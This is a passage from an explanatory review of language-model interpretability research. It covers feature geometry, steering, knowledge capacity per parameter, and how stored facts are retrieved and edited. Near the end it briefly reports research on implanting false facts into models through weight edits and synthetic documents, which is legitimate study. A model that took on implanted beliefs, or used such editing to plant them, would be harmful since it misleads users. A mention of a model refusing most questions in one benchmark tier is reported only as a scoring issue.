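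Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the space containing the whole curve. In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping entries respond at each point and no small group accounts for the curve. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found dilution. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the final digit and others to the decade. In the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, ten entries covered the 150 character counts, with two or three active at a time.

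Fragmentation could partly explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since two runs can cut the same curve in different places and reconstruct it equally well. It also means that a dictionary can have more entries than there are features, since those ten entries describe a single count.

Reassembling a curve from separate dictionary entries is difficult. Grouping entries by direction revealed the circles in GPT-2 but failed in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by whether they tend to activate together or separately worked better, recovering known curves and revealing a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard this as an unreliable workaround until someone builds a dictionary whose basic units are curves and surfaces.

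### Steering around the circle

Ordinary steering moves an activation vector in a straight line. If the weekdays lie on a perfect circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where normal prompts rarely produce vectors. The midpoint of that path is only 22% as far from the centre as any day is.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this straight path with one that follows the curve. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with successive points along each path. On the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more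 likely than any single day.

The table gives the average distance between the model's output probabilities and those it produces without intervention. Lower is more natural.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activation vectors that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did, though the match was much looser for ages than for the other tasks.

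Both methods start and end at the same points, so the curved path helps only with the values in between. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from it. The advantage should also depend on the curvature, and in *Curveball Steering* (2026) the gain on artificial data grew as the surface became more curved. Fitting the curve requires labelled values, which many behaviours lack. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to learn the surface from unlabelled data instead.

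### Categories and subcategories

A hierarchy needs a different arrangement, because a bird is always an animal but needn't be a sparrow. Park and colleagues' extension of the linear hypothesis to concepts without opposites (see the section on directions) implies that the difference between the vectors for a subcategory and its parent should be perpendicular to the parent's vector. According to *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), this is because making a concept more specific shouldn't interfere with the broader one.

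Suppose that "animal" is (2, 0, 0), and that birds, mammals and fish are

$$(2,\,1,\,0), \qquad \left(2,\,-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(2,\,-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

All three subcategories have an inner product of 4 with "animal", the same as "animal" has with itself. A later layer can therefore read "animal" whichever kind it is. The three subcategories form a triangle, and four would form a tetrahedron. Such flat-sided shapes are called polytopes. Park and colleagues reported both polytopes and perpendicular differences in Gemma and Llama 3.

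*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, objects that random data produce similar results. Random points form polytopes too, since three almost always form a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Perpendicular differences can also arise from how researchers construct the vectors. For example, suppose four unrelated words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the "category" is the average of all four vectors and the "subcategory" is the average of the first two, the category's inner product with the subcategory is 1/4, the same as its inner product with itself. The difference between the subcategory and the category is therefore exactly perpendicular to the category.

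An obvious check is to pair each subcategory with the wrong parent and see whether the condition fails. In the example, it would fail for a category made of four other words, so even meaningless groups would pass this check. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes hierarchical geometry to the way words occur together. On that account, the pattern reflects real regularities in text, but it isn't good evidence that language models have a special mechanism for hierarchies.

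### Who bites whom

If a sentence's vector is the sum of one vector per word, then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector, because order doesn't matter in addition. To distinguish the two sentences, a network could give "dog as subject" and "dog as object" unrelated directions. It would then need a direction for every combination of word and role, and anything it learned about dogs as subjects wouldn't carry over to dogs as objects.

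Role-filler binding builds the combinations from reusable parts. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and binding them multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other to give the matrix $f r^{\top}$. A sentence is the sum of these matrices, called a tensor product representation. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences,

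$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying either matrix by the subject vector recovers the subject, which is (1, 0), or "dog", for the first matrix and (0, 1), or "man", for the second. If the role vectors overlap, a separate reading vector for each role recovers the word in that role, as reading vectors did for "cat" and "happy".

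In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy tested whether real models have this structure. They trained an encoder to build such matrices and map them linearly onto the activation vectors of frozen models. Every sentence followed the pattern "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. At the full stop, the encoder explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, and it explained over 90% in three embedding models.

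They then used the encoder to calculate how an activation vector should change when, for example, "actor" replaces "linguist" as the subject. Patching with the calculated change had nearly the same effect on the model's answers as patching with a real activation vector, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions. So the encoder captures differences that the model uses.

These results don't establish that the models reuse one vector for a word in different roles. In the patching experiments, the encoder had 128 numbers for each word and four for each role, enough to give every combination of the 82 words and three roles an unrelated direction. It could therefore fit a model that shares nothing between roles. In an exploratory test, the encoder also worked for combinations missing from its training data, which is better evidence of sharing. Because the subject is always the first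 noun in the fixed pattern, a model that tracked only word order would give the same results.

### An extension of the direction view

Most of these findings fit a broader version of the linear representation hypothesis. Modell and colleagues write it as

$$h(t) = \sum_i \rho_i(t)\,v_i(t) ,$$

where $\rho_i(t)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $v_i(t)$ is a unit vector that can move within a small subspace belonging to that feature. If $v_i$ never moves, this is the original hypothesis. For weekdays it moves around a circle. The vector is still a sum, so Engels and colleagues call their features linear in one sense and non-linear in another. Role bindings fit as well, since each combination of word and role adds one vector to the sum.

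Only the strong form of the original hypothesis fails. The inner product with a single direction cannot identify every day on a circle, because days at equal angles from that direction get the same value. A neuron whose weights point toward Wednesday can still detect that day with a high enough threshold, even when the number of the day isn't easy to read.

Multidimensional features also change the capacity calculations. A circle occupies two dimensions and the character count about six, so whole subspaces, rather than single directions, have to be nearly perpendicular. A space therefore has room for fewer of these features than of one-dimensional ones.

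Nobody knows how many features need this treatment. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary entries by how irreducible they looked, the circle for days came 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. They found few other interpretable examples, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues found many more curves, but they had chosen concepts that vary continuously, such as age and temperature.

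## How many bits of fact the weights can hold

Curves, bindings and overlapping directions are all found in the activation vector. The weights hold the facts, and their capacity is measured in bits of fact per parameter. To measure it, researchers need to know exactly how much information a set of facts contains. Nobody knows this for Wikipedia, so they use invented facts instead.

### The size of a fact

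Early studies counted facts. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, found that a network with 55 million parameters could store a million facts at 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could store seven million. But some facts contain more information than others. If a birth city is equally likely to be any of 200 cities, storing it takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, while a birth date drawn from 67,200 equally likely possibilities takes about 16.

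For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote a program that generates fictional people and a short English biography of each. It picks nearly every attribute at random, so knowing one attribute doesn't help predict another.

| Attribute | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
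| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |

The total is about 47.6 bits per person. Facts about one million people therefore take up about 48 million bits, or about 24 million parameters at 2 bits each. The network also has to learn which million of the 160 million possible names are in use, which adds about 7 bits per person and raises the total to about 27 million parameters.

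The counting argument that limited how many new features a layer can compute also sets the minimum here. The weights must contain at least the 48 million bits needed to specify the facts. At 16 bits per weight, 3 million weights could in principle be enough. The experiments measure how close training gets to that limit.

A network can also know a fact partly. If it gives the right answer probability $p$, and there were $n$ equally likely answers to begin with, it has learned

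$$\log_2 n + \log_2 p$$

bits. A network that has narrowed a birth date to four equally likely days still lacks 2 of the 16 bits, so it gets credit for 14. Adding up these credits and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million invented people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in varying sentences. The best networks stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter across this range, and none stored more than 2.3. When the facts required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, which left a little spare capacity, the networks recalled nearly all of them.

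Other conditions lowered the figure, sometimes drastically. The last three values in the table follow from the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, with weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| The same, with weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| 32 experts per layer, 1,000 times | About 1.5 |
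| Seven-eighths junk text, useful facts seen 100 times | About 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker on useful text | About 0.5 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm, so trained networks can use about a quarter of the capacity of 8-bit weights. The loss at 4 bits may come partly from rounding after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training with low precision from the start might do better.

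The networks with experts used only 8.8% of their parameters on any one token. Their capacity fell by a factor of 1.3, far less than the factor of 11 expected if only those parameters counted, presumably because different experts can hold different facts. Attention weights can hold facts too, since networks without any MLPs still reached about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs reduced the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5.

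The junk consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared even once. The networks learned almost nothing about these people, but the junk made them learn the useful facts much more slowly. An equal amount of junk about just 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. Putting a special token before every useful biography, without any explanation of what it meant, recovered much of the loss. In real training data, a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page could serve the same purpose.

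At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 290 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Those texts total about 20 billion words, so the estimate holds only if they average less than 0.7 bits of fact per word, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe but did not measure. The 14 billion figure is better read as what such a model could hold under good conditions, because their largest network was 14 times smaller than this and real training text contains a lot of junk and many facts that appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

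### Filling a network with random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead of language. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carried 704. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a network can predict it only by memorising it.

A standard compression method can encode a text to which a model gives probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The network has therefore memorised

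$$704 + \log_2 p$$

bits of a sequence, the saving that it makes possible. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with more and more sequences until the total stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete sequences.

They estimate the overall capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. These are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

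Once a network is full, it memorises less of each random sequence as more are added. With real web text, the network's predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly beyond that point, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can't store every passage separately has to save space by learning what the passages have in common. With enough training text, their networks completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages, so the successful completions came from general patterns.

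### Why the two figures differ

The two experiments count different things. In the biography experiment, some weights must handle English sentences and the many ways of stating a birth date. The experiment includes these weights in its parameter count but doesn't count what they store as fact. In the random-text experiment, every memorised token counts. The amount of repetition in training also differed. By the time the 6.86-million-parameter network was full, it could have trained on each sequence more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

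Numerical precision doesn't explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower figure from the losses of networks trained with 16-bit numbers, before any quantization (rounding the weights), although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made through quantization.

A third experiment suggests that both of the other explanations are incomplete. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts without any English around them and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. On the larger datasets, their models still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. However, they required every answer to be correct, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memories. Nobody has settled how much each difference matters, so 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable working range.

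### What width adds

Allen-Zhu and Li found that wide, shallow networks stored as much as narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters, though single-layer networks stored slightly less. Widening a network without changing its depth increases its capacity, but it also adds weights. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each block.

Basareh and colleagues seem to report a far stronger result, that capacity grows exponentially with width. Each of their facts links a subject and a relation to an object, as "Paris" and "capital of" link to "France", but the objects are chosen at random. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could answer every question correctly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

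For the largest dataset, 19 coordinates were enough, and the block had 4,617 weights. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 150 per weight, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the lookup table, which gives each of the 16,640 entities its own vector and makes up 99% of the parameters. Including the table brings the figure back to 2.2 bits per parameter.

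Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary, so they can't add a token for every new person or place. Basareh and colleagues imitated this by keeping 9,216 facts but cutting the entities from 9,216 to 96, with more relations between them. The lookup table shrank, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Both networks store roughly 2 bits per parameter (2.2 and 1.8).

The number of facts a network can store depends on its total number of parameters. Its vectors only have to be wide enough to single out one answer among all the candidates. The required width grows slowly with the number of candidates, much as the dimension needed to fit a set of nearly perpendicular directions grows with the logarithm of their number. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, both use vectors with 7,168 coordinates, but Kimi K3 has 75% more parameters and should have room for more facts.

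The effect of depth is less clear. In networks with 8 coordinates, capacity grew less than proportionally with the number of layers. But the deeper networks used most of their training time, so longer training might have raised their scores.

### Measuring real models with obscure questions

Invented facts can't show how much a released model has stored. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried to measure that with 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year a minor museum or sports club was founded, or a little-known computer scientist's subfield and one piece of related work. A founding year that could be any of the last 500 takes about 9 bits to store.

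Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six models of increasing size. The final analysis leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and scores each model by its average accuracy over the tiers. For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the fitted line is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + \text{constant} ,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points. The straight line partly reflects the design, since the models that Li used to sort the questions grow by large multiples from tier to tier. But only five of the 93 models had a part in the sorting, and the rest still fall close to the line.

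Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than the parameters active per token, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the experiments on invented biographies, but the gap is probably exaggerated. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that such a narrow range lowers the $R^2$ for active parameters. In the first version of the paper, which they checked, the typical error in estimating a model's size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

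Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models. The 90% band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, which puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. Even that range may be too narrow. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and the revised version stopped penalising wrong answers.

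Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so there is little data to fit the top of the line. The scoring also treats a refusal as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in one difficult tier it refused 85% of the questions, while the older model refused 15%, so its low score may have little to do with what its weights contain.

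### Skills shrink, rare facts don't

The result that has held up best is Li's finding that accuracy at a fixed model size shows no clear improvement over time. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier research on general benchmarks had found that models of a given capability halve in size about every 3.5 months, and the same trend here would have raised accuracy by 1.29 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis in Li's first version with several sets of controls and reached the same conclusion each time.

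The 95% confidence interval still allows a modest gain. At its upper end, a new model would know about as much as a year-old model 1.8 times its size, whereas the general trend would imply a factor of 11.

Li also calculated the monthly gain at fixed size on other tests, mostly from scores that developers had published.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Open models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
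| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Knowledge probes | Rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |

Developers have therefore made models of a given size much better at reasoning, but have hardly increased the number of rare facts they hold. This makes sense because one rule applies to any number of questions. A network that has learned to add doesn't need to store every sum, but knowing when one museum opened doesn't help it work out when another did.

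Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested models that run the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. On invented biographies, networks that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as networks that ran them once. On arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, a three-layer network improved from 11% to 92% when it ran its layers four times. An ordinary 12-layer network, with the same amount of computation and four times as many layers to store, reached 35%.

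Reasoning before answering doesn't add stored facts either. In 30 pairs of models tested on Li's questions, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier. DeepSeek's comparison of its two V4 models fits this pattern.

A network can store a fact in fewer bits if other facts imply it, but otherwise it needs the fact's full number of bits. In the biographies, the city where a person worked took no extra bits because it followed from the employer. Basareh and colleagues found that networks also needed less width when a relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does.

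Despite the flat trend, today's models may still have room for more facts. A model may lack a fact simply because its training text rarely states it. For prominent places and institutions, Li found that models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Similarly, models that saw each biography only 100 times stored half as many bits as they could hold. Repeating rare facts more often during training might fit more of them into a model of the same size, up to the limit of a few bits per parameter.

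## How a stored fact is retrieved

A model with 7 billion parameters can store roughly 14 billion bits of factual knowledge, but answering a prompt about the capital of France takes only a few of them. The model retrieves those bits by multiplying activation vectors by matrices, not by searching a list of facts. One multiplication can retrieve a fact if the matrix works as an associative memory, which takes a key and returns the associated answer.

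### A matrix as a memory

To store one pair, combine the answer's vector $u$ and the key's vector $e$ into the matrix $u e^{\top}$, called their outer product, just as role-filler binding combined words with roles in "dog bites man". To store many pairs, add up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_i u_i e_i^{\top} .$$

Let the keys for France and Japan be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the answers be (0.6, 0.8) for Paris and (0.8, −0.6) for Tokyo. Then

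$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

and multiplying $W$ by the key for France gives (0.6, 0.8), which is Paris.

Retrieval is exact here because the keys are perpendicular. But 4,096 dimensions have room for only 4,096 perpendicular keys. With more pairs than that, the keys overlap, and each retrieval also brings back a little of the other answers:

$$W e_j = u_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (e_i \cdot e_j)\, u_i .$$

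Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 200,000 pairs, and the keys and answers are random vectors of length 1. Two random keys typically overlap by 1/64, so looking up one key also returns each of the other 199,999 answers at about 1/64 of its strength. Together these form a noise vector of length √(200,000/4,096), or about 7. The right answer has length 1, so it makes up only about 2% of the output's squared length.

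The network can still pick out the right answer because it only has to compare the retrieved vector with a list of candidates. The right candidate's score, its inner product with the retrieved vector, is about 1. An unwanted answer affects a candidate's score only through two overlaps, one between the keys and one between the answers, so it contributes about 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096. Adding 200,000 such contributions with random signs gives noise of about √200,000/4,096, or 0.11. The largest of $N$ such noise values is usually no more than about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the typical size, so with $N$ = 200,000 the best wrong candidate usually scores no more than about 0.54, compared with about 1 for the right one.

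| Pairs in the matrix | Right answer's share of squared length | Noise on one candidate | Best wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 200,000 | 2% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.35 | 1.9 |

The right answer's score varies by about 0.11 as well, so a few of the 200,000 keys will probably return a wrong answer. With 2 million pairs, the memory fails. Retrieval breaks down as the best wrong score, $\sqrt{2N\ln N}/d$, approaches 1, which happens when

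$$N \ln N \approx \frac{d^2}{2} .$$

The right-hand side is half the number of weights, so apart from the logarithm, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of weights rather than the number of dimensions. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 quadruples the weights and raises the breaking point from about 630,000 pairs to 2.3 million.

This matrix still stores facts inefficiently. Choosing one of 200,000 answers takes 17.6 bits, so the pairs amount to about 0.2 bits per weight, a tenth of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained networks. Simply adding outer products does not cancel the overlaps that interfere most with retrieval, but longer training can.

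A transformer adds the whole retrieved vector, including the noise, to the residual stream. Any later layer that reads another feature from the stream picks up noise of about 0.11. If ten layers each added a vector like this one, the noise would reach about 0.35. A layer of MLP neurons can add less noise, since a neuron that doesn't fire adds nothing.

### What theory proves about transformers

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a $d \times d$ matrix can store close to $d^2$ random pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Older theory gave a capacity of only about $d$ patterns for a Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that has to reproduce the stored pattern itself. The matrix only has to rank the right answer first, which is much easier.

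The proof guarantees far less capacity than the calculation above suggests. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) states that the proof requires $d^2$, the number of weights, to be much larger than $N(\log N)^4$. For 200,000 pairs, $N(\log N)^4$ is over 4 billion, while the matrix has 17 million weights. But when Nichani and colleagues trained matrices and required 99% accuracy, the number of weights they needed grew only as $N \log N$.

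The theorem also requires every key to have a different answer, but many real facts share the same answer. Suppose the 200,000 keys stand for athletes and the only answers are three sports. The score for basketball then includes the overlaps between one athlete's key and the keys of about 67,000 basketball players, which add up to noise of about 4, while the signal is 1. In such cases, the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about $d$.

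An MLP can get around this problem. In the construction that Nichani and colleagues use, each neuron has a random input vector, and its output vector is a blend of all the answers, weighted by how well that neuron's input vector matches each key. With enough neurons, the layer as a whole computes approximately

$$\sum_i (e_i \cdot e)^p\, u_i ,$$

where $e$ is the incoming key and $p$ is a whole number. If $p$ is 3, an overlap of 1/64 shrinks to 1/262,144, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. The noise from the 67,000 basketball players drops from 4 to less than 0.01. The number of facts that fit is again proportional to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors.

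In this construction, every neuron contributes to every fact, and each neuron's output vector is a mixture that would look meaningless on inspection. So a network can store facts efficiently without having any neurons that people could interpret. The construction does not show whether trained networks store facts this way.

A model also has to find the subject and the relation in the prompt. Nichani and colleagues built a task in which one subject token and one relation token, such as "France" and "capital", appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer. They proved that one attention layer followed by an MLP can answer every question if either the attention layer or the MLP has about as many weights as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors.

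In the version that uses only attention, one head attends to "France" and adds the vectors of every answer about France, such as Paris and the euro. Another attends to "capital" and adds the vectors of every capital, such as Paris, Tokyo and Cairo. Paris gets the highest score because it is added twice, while every other answer is added at most once. In the version with an MLP, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP uses the sum as a key to look up the answer.

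These proofs show that suitable weights exist, and in experiments with small one-layer transformers, training found such weights. The number of facts the transformers learned was proportional to their total number of parameters, and more attention weights could compensate for fewer MLP weights. That fits the earlier finding that GPT-type models rely more on early MLPs for facts, while Qwen relies more on attention.

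Nichani and colleagues also proved that, during training, a simplified transformer with many more subjects than relations learns the relations before the individual facts. For a while, it answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. They call this the hallucination stage, and they also saw it in a small transformer with ordinary attention. Large models may go through the same stage for facts they have seen only a few times, but Nichani and colleagues didn't test that.

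### The stages of recall in a language model

Names in real text often take several tokens, and completing a prompt usually requires one attribute among many. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and found that the model retrieves the sport in three stages.

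First, attention in layers 0 and 1 copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that one activation vector contains the whole name. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector from which a linear probe can read the athlete's sport. Finally, a few attention heads in the middle and late layers copy the sport to the last position, where it raises the score of "basketball".

In the second stage, the vector at "Jordan" can't depend on the words "plays the sport of", because attention can't use later tokens. If the prompt could just as well continue with a question about Jordan's team or birthplace, the model has to write those attributes into the vector too, so much of what it retrieves will go unused. Nanda and colleagues call the result a multi-token embedding, comparing it to an entry in the lookup table of token vectors that stands for a whole name instead of a single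 token.

Mor Geva and colleagues had described similar stages earlier in 2023. They blocked the last position from attending to particular words, a few layers at a time, and measured how much recall worsened. Information about the relation reached the last position in earlier layers than the subject's attributes did. So by the time the attributes arrive, the last position already contains information about which one is needed to complete the prompt.

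### The experiments behind this picture

#### Key-value memories

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) traces the view of MLPs as key-value stores to 2021 work by Geva and another group of colleagues. Without its activation function, an MLP is exactly the matrix memory above, with one outer product per neuron.

Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the passages that most strongly activated selected neurons. Human reviewers found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for each neuron. In the upper layers, a neuron's output vector favoured the word that came next in its top passage only a few percent of the time, but this was much more often than chance.

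That is good evidence that neurons respond to patterns, but weak evidence that each one stores a fact. The top passages show only what a neuron responds to most strongly. In at least two-thirds of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron, so the layer's output came from several neurons combined.

Later experiments support the idea that the output vectors contain knowledge. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues on two 7-billion-parameter models. Some neurons in these models have output vectors that strongly favour words connected with one concept, and disabling those neurons made the models worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

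Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate the concepts within one neuron. They search for a direction close to the neuron's weight vector that gives high scores to a few words and has little effect on the rest. They then set those words aside and search again, 50 times in all. Removing one of these directions from a weight vector stopped the neuron from responding to one kind of input, or from promoting one concept, and left its other functions mostly intact. For 58–71% of the directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, text matching the direction's description activated the neuron more than other text did, compared with 20–25% for a random baseline. A single key or value vector can therefore serve several concepts, just as a matrix can hold many outer products.

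#### Causal tracing and editing

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to try to locate facts in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model a prompt about a subject, such as the Space Needle, and added random noise to the subject's token vectors so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one activation vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, in the middle layers, often brought the right answer back, and the MLPs in those layers seemed responsible.

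The researchers then edited an MLP's output matrix as if it were an associative memory. Leaving out a correction for the overlaps among common keys, the change is

$$W' = W + (u_{\text{new}} - W e)\, e^{\top} ,$$

where $e$ is the subject's key, of length 1, and $u_{\text{new}}$ is the new answer. Multiplying $W'$ by $e$ now gives $u_{\text{new}}$. For any other key, the output changes only in proportion to that key's overlap with $e$. To choose $u_{\text{new}}$, they searched for a vector that made the model give the new answer. In their best-known example, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers to related prompts often changed to match.

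The success of the edits is weak evidence that tracing had found where the facts were stored. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues examined many facts and found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

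Tracing restores activation vectors, so it finds where information about the subject passes through the network. Editing, by contrast, changes weights, and it can succeed wherever a new vector can reach the output. A fact could therefore come from several earlier layers and still be easy to override in a later one.

Nanda raises a related objection in a comment on the Google DeepMind project, writing that this kind of editing inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones" and perhaps suppresses the old ones, but doesn't rewrite them. If five layers each contribute to "Paris", a strong enough vector for "Rome" from one layer can outweigh them. The same doubt applies to any attempt to locate a fact by training the model to give a different answer, because the training might cancel the old fact by changing a different part of the model.

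A few correct answers are therefore poor evidence that an edit has replaced a fact. *Believe It or Not* (October 2025) introduced a more thorough test of implanted facts, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Even training a model on many artificial documents that state the new fact only sometimes produced what the researchers would call a genuine belief.

#### Linear maps for relations

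Evan Hernandez and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a relation as a whole could be one linear map. For "capital of", they looked for a matrix $R$ and a constant vector $b$ such that

$$u \approx R\,h + b$$

for every country, where $h$ is the activation vector at the country's name and $u$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the capital. They estimated the map from how the model's output responded to small changes in $h$, averaged over a handful of examples, and tested it on other subjects. Of 47 relations, about half had a map that reproduced most of the model's answers.

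The map has to be tested on subjects it wasn't fitted to, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can hold 200,000 arbitrary pairs. A map fitted to all the world's countries would therefore reproduce their capitals even if the vectors had no structure in common. A map estimated from a few countries can't have memorised the rest, so when it gives their capitals correctly, it must be using information that earlier layers had already put in the vectors. This agrees with the second stage in Pythia.

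The other half of the relations is a problem for any account that treats recall as linear. The model often gave the right answers for these relations too, so the facts were stored in it, but no single linear map reproduced those answers. Merullo and colleagues' example of companies and their chief executives is another such case. Even when a map works, it shows how a later layer could read the capital out of the vector for "France" but explains little about how the early layers put it there.

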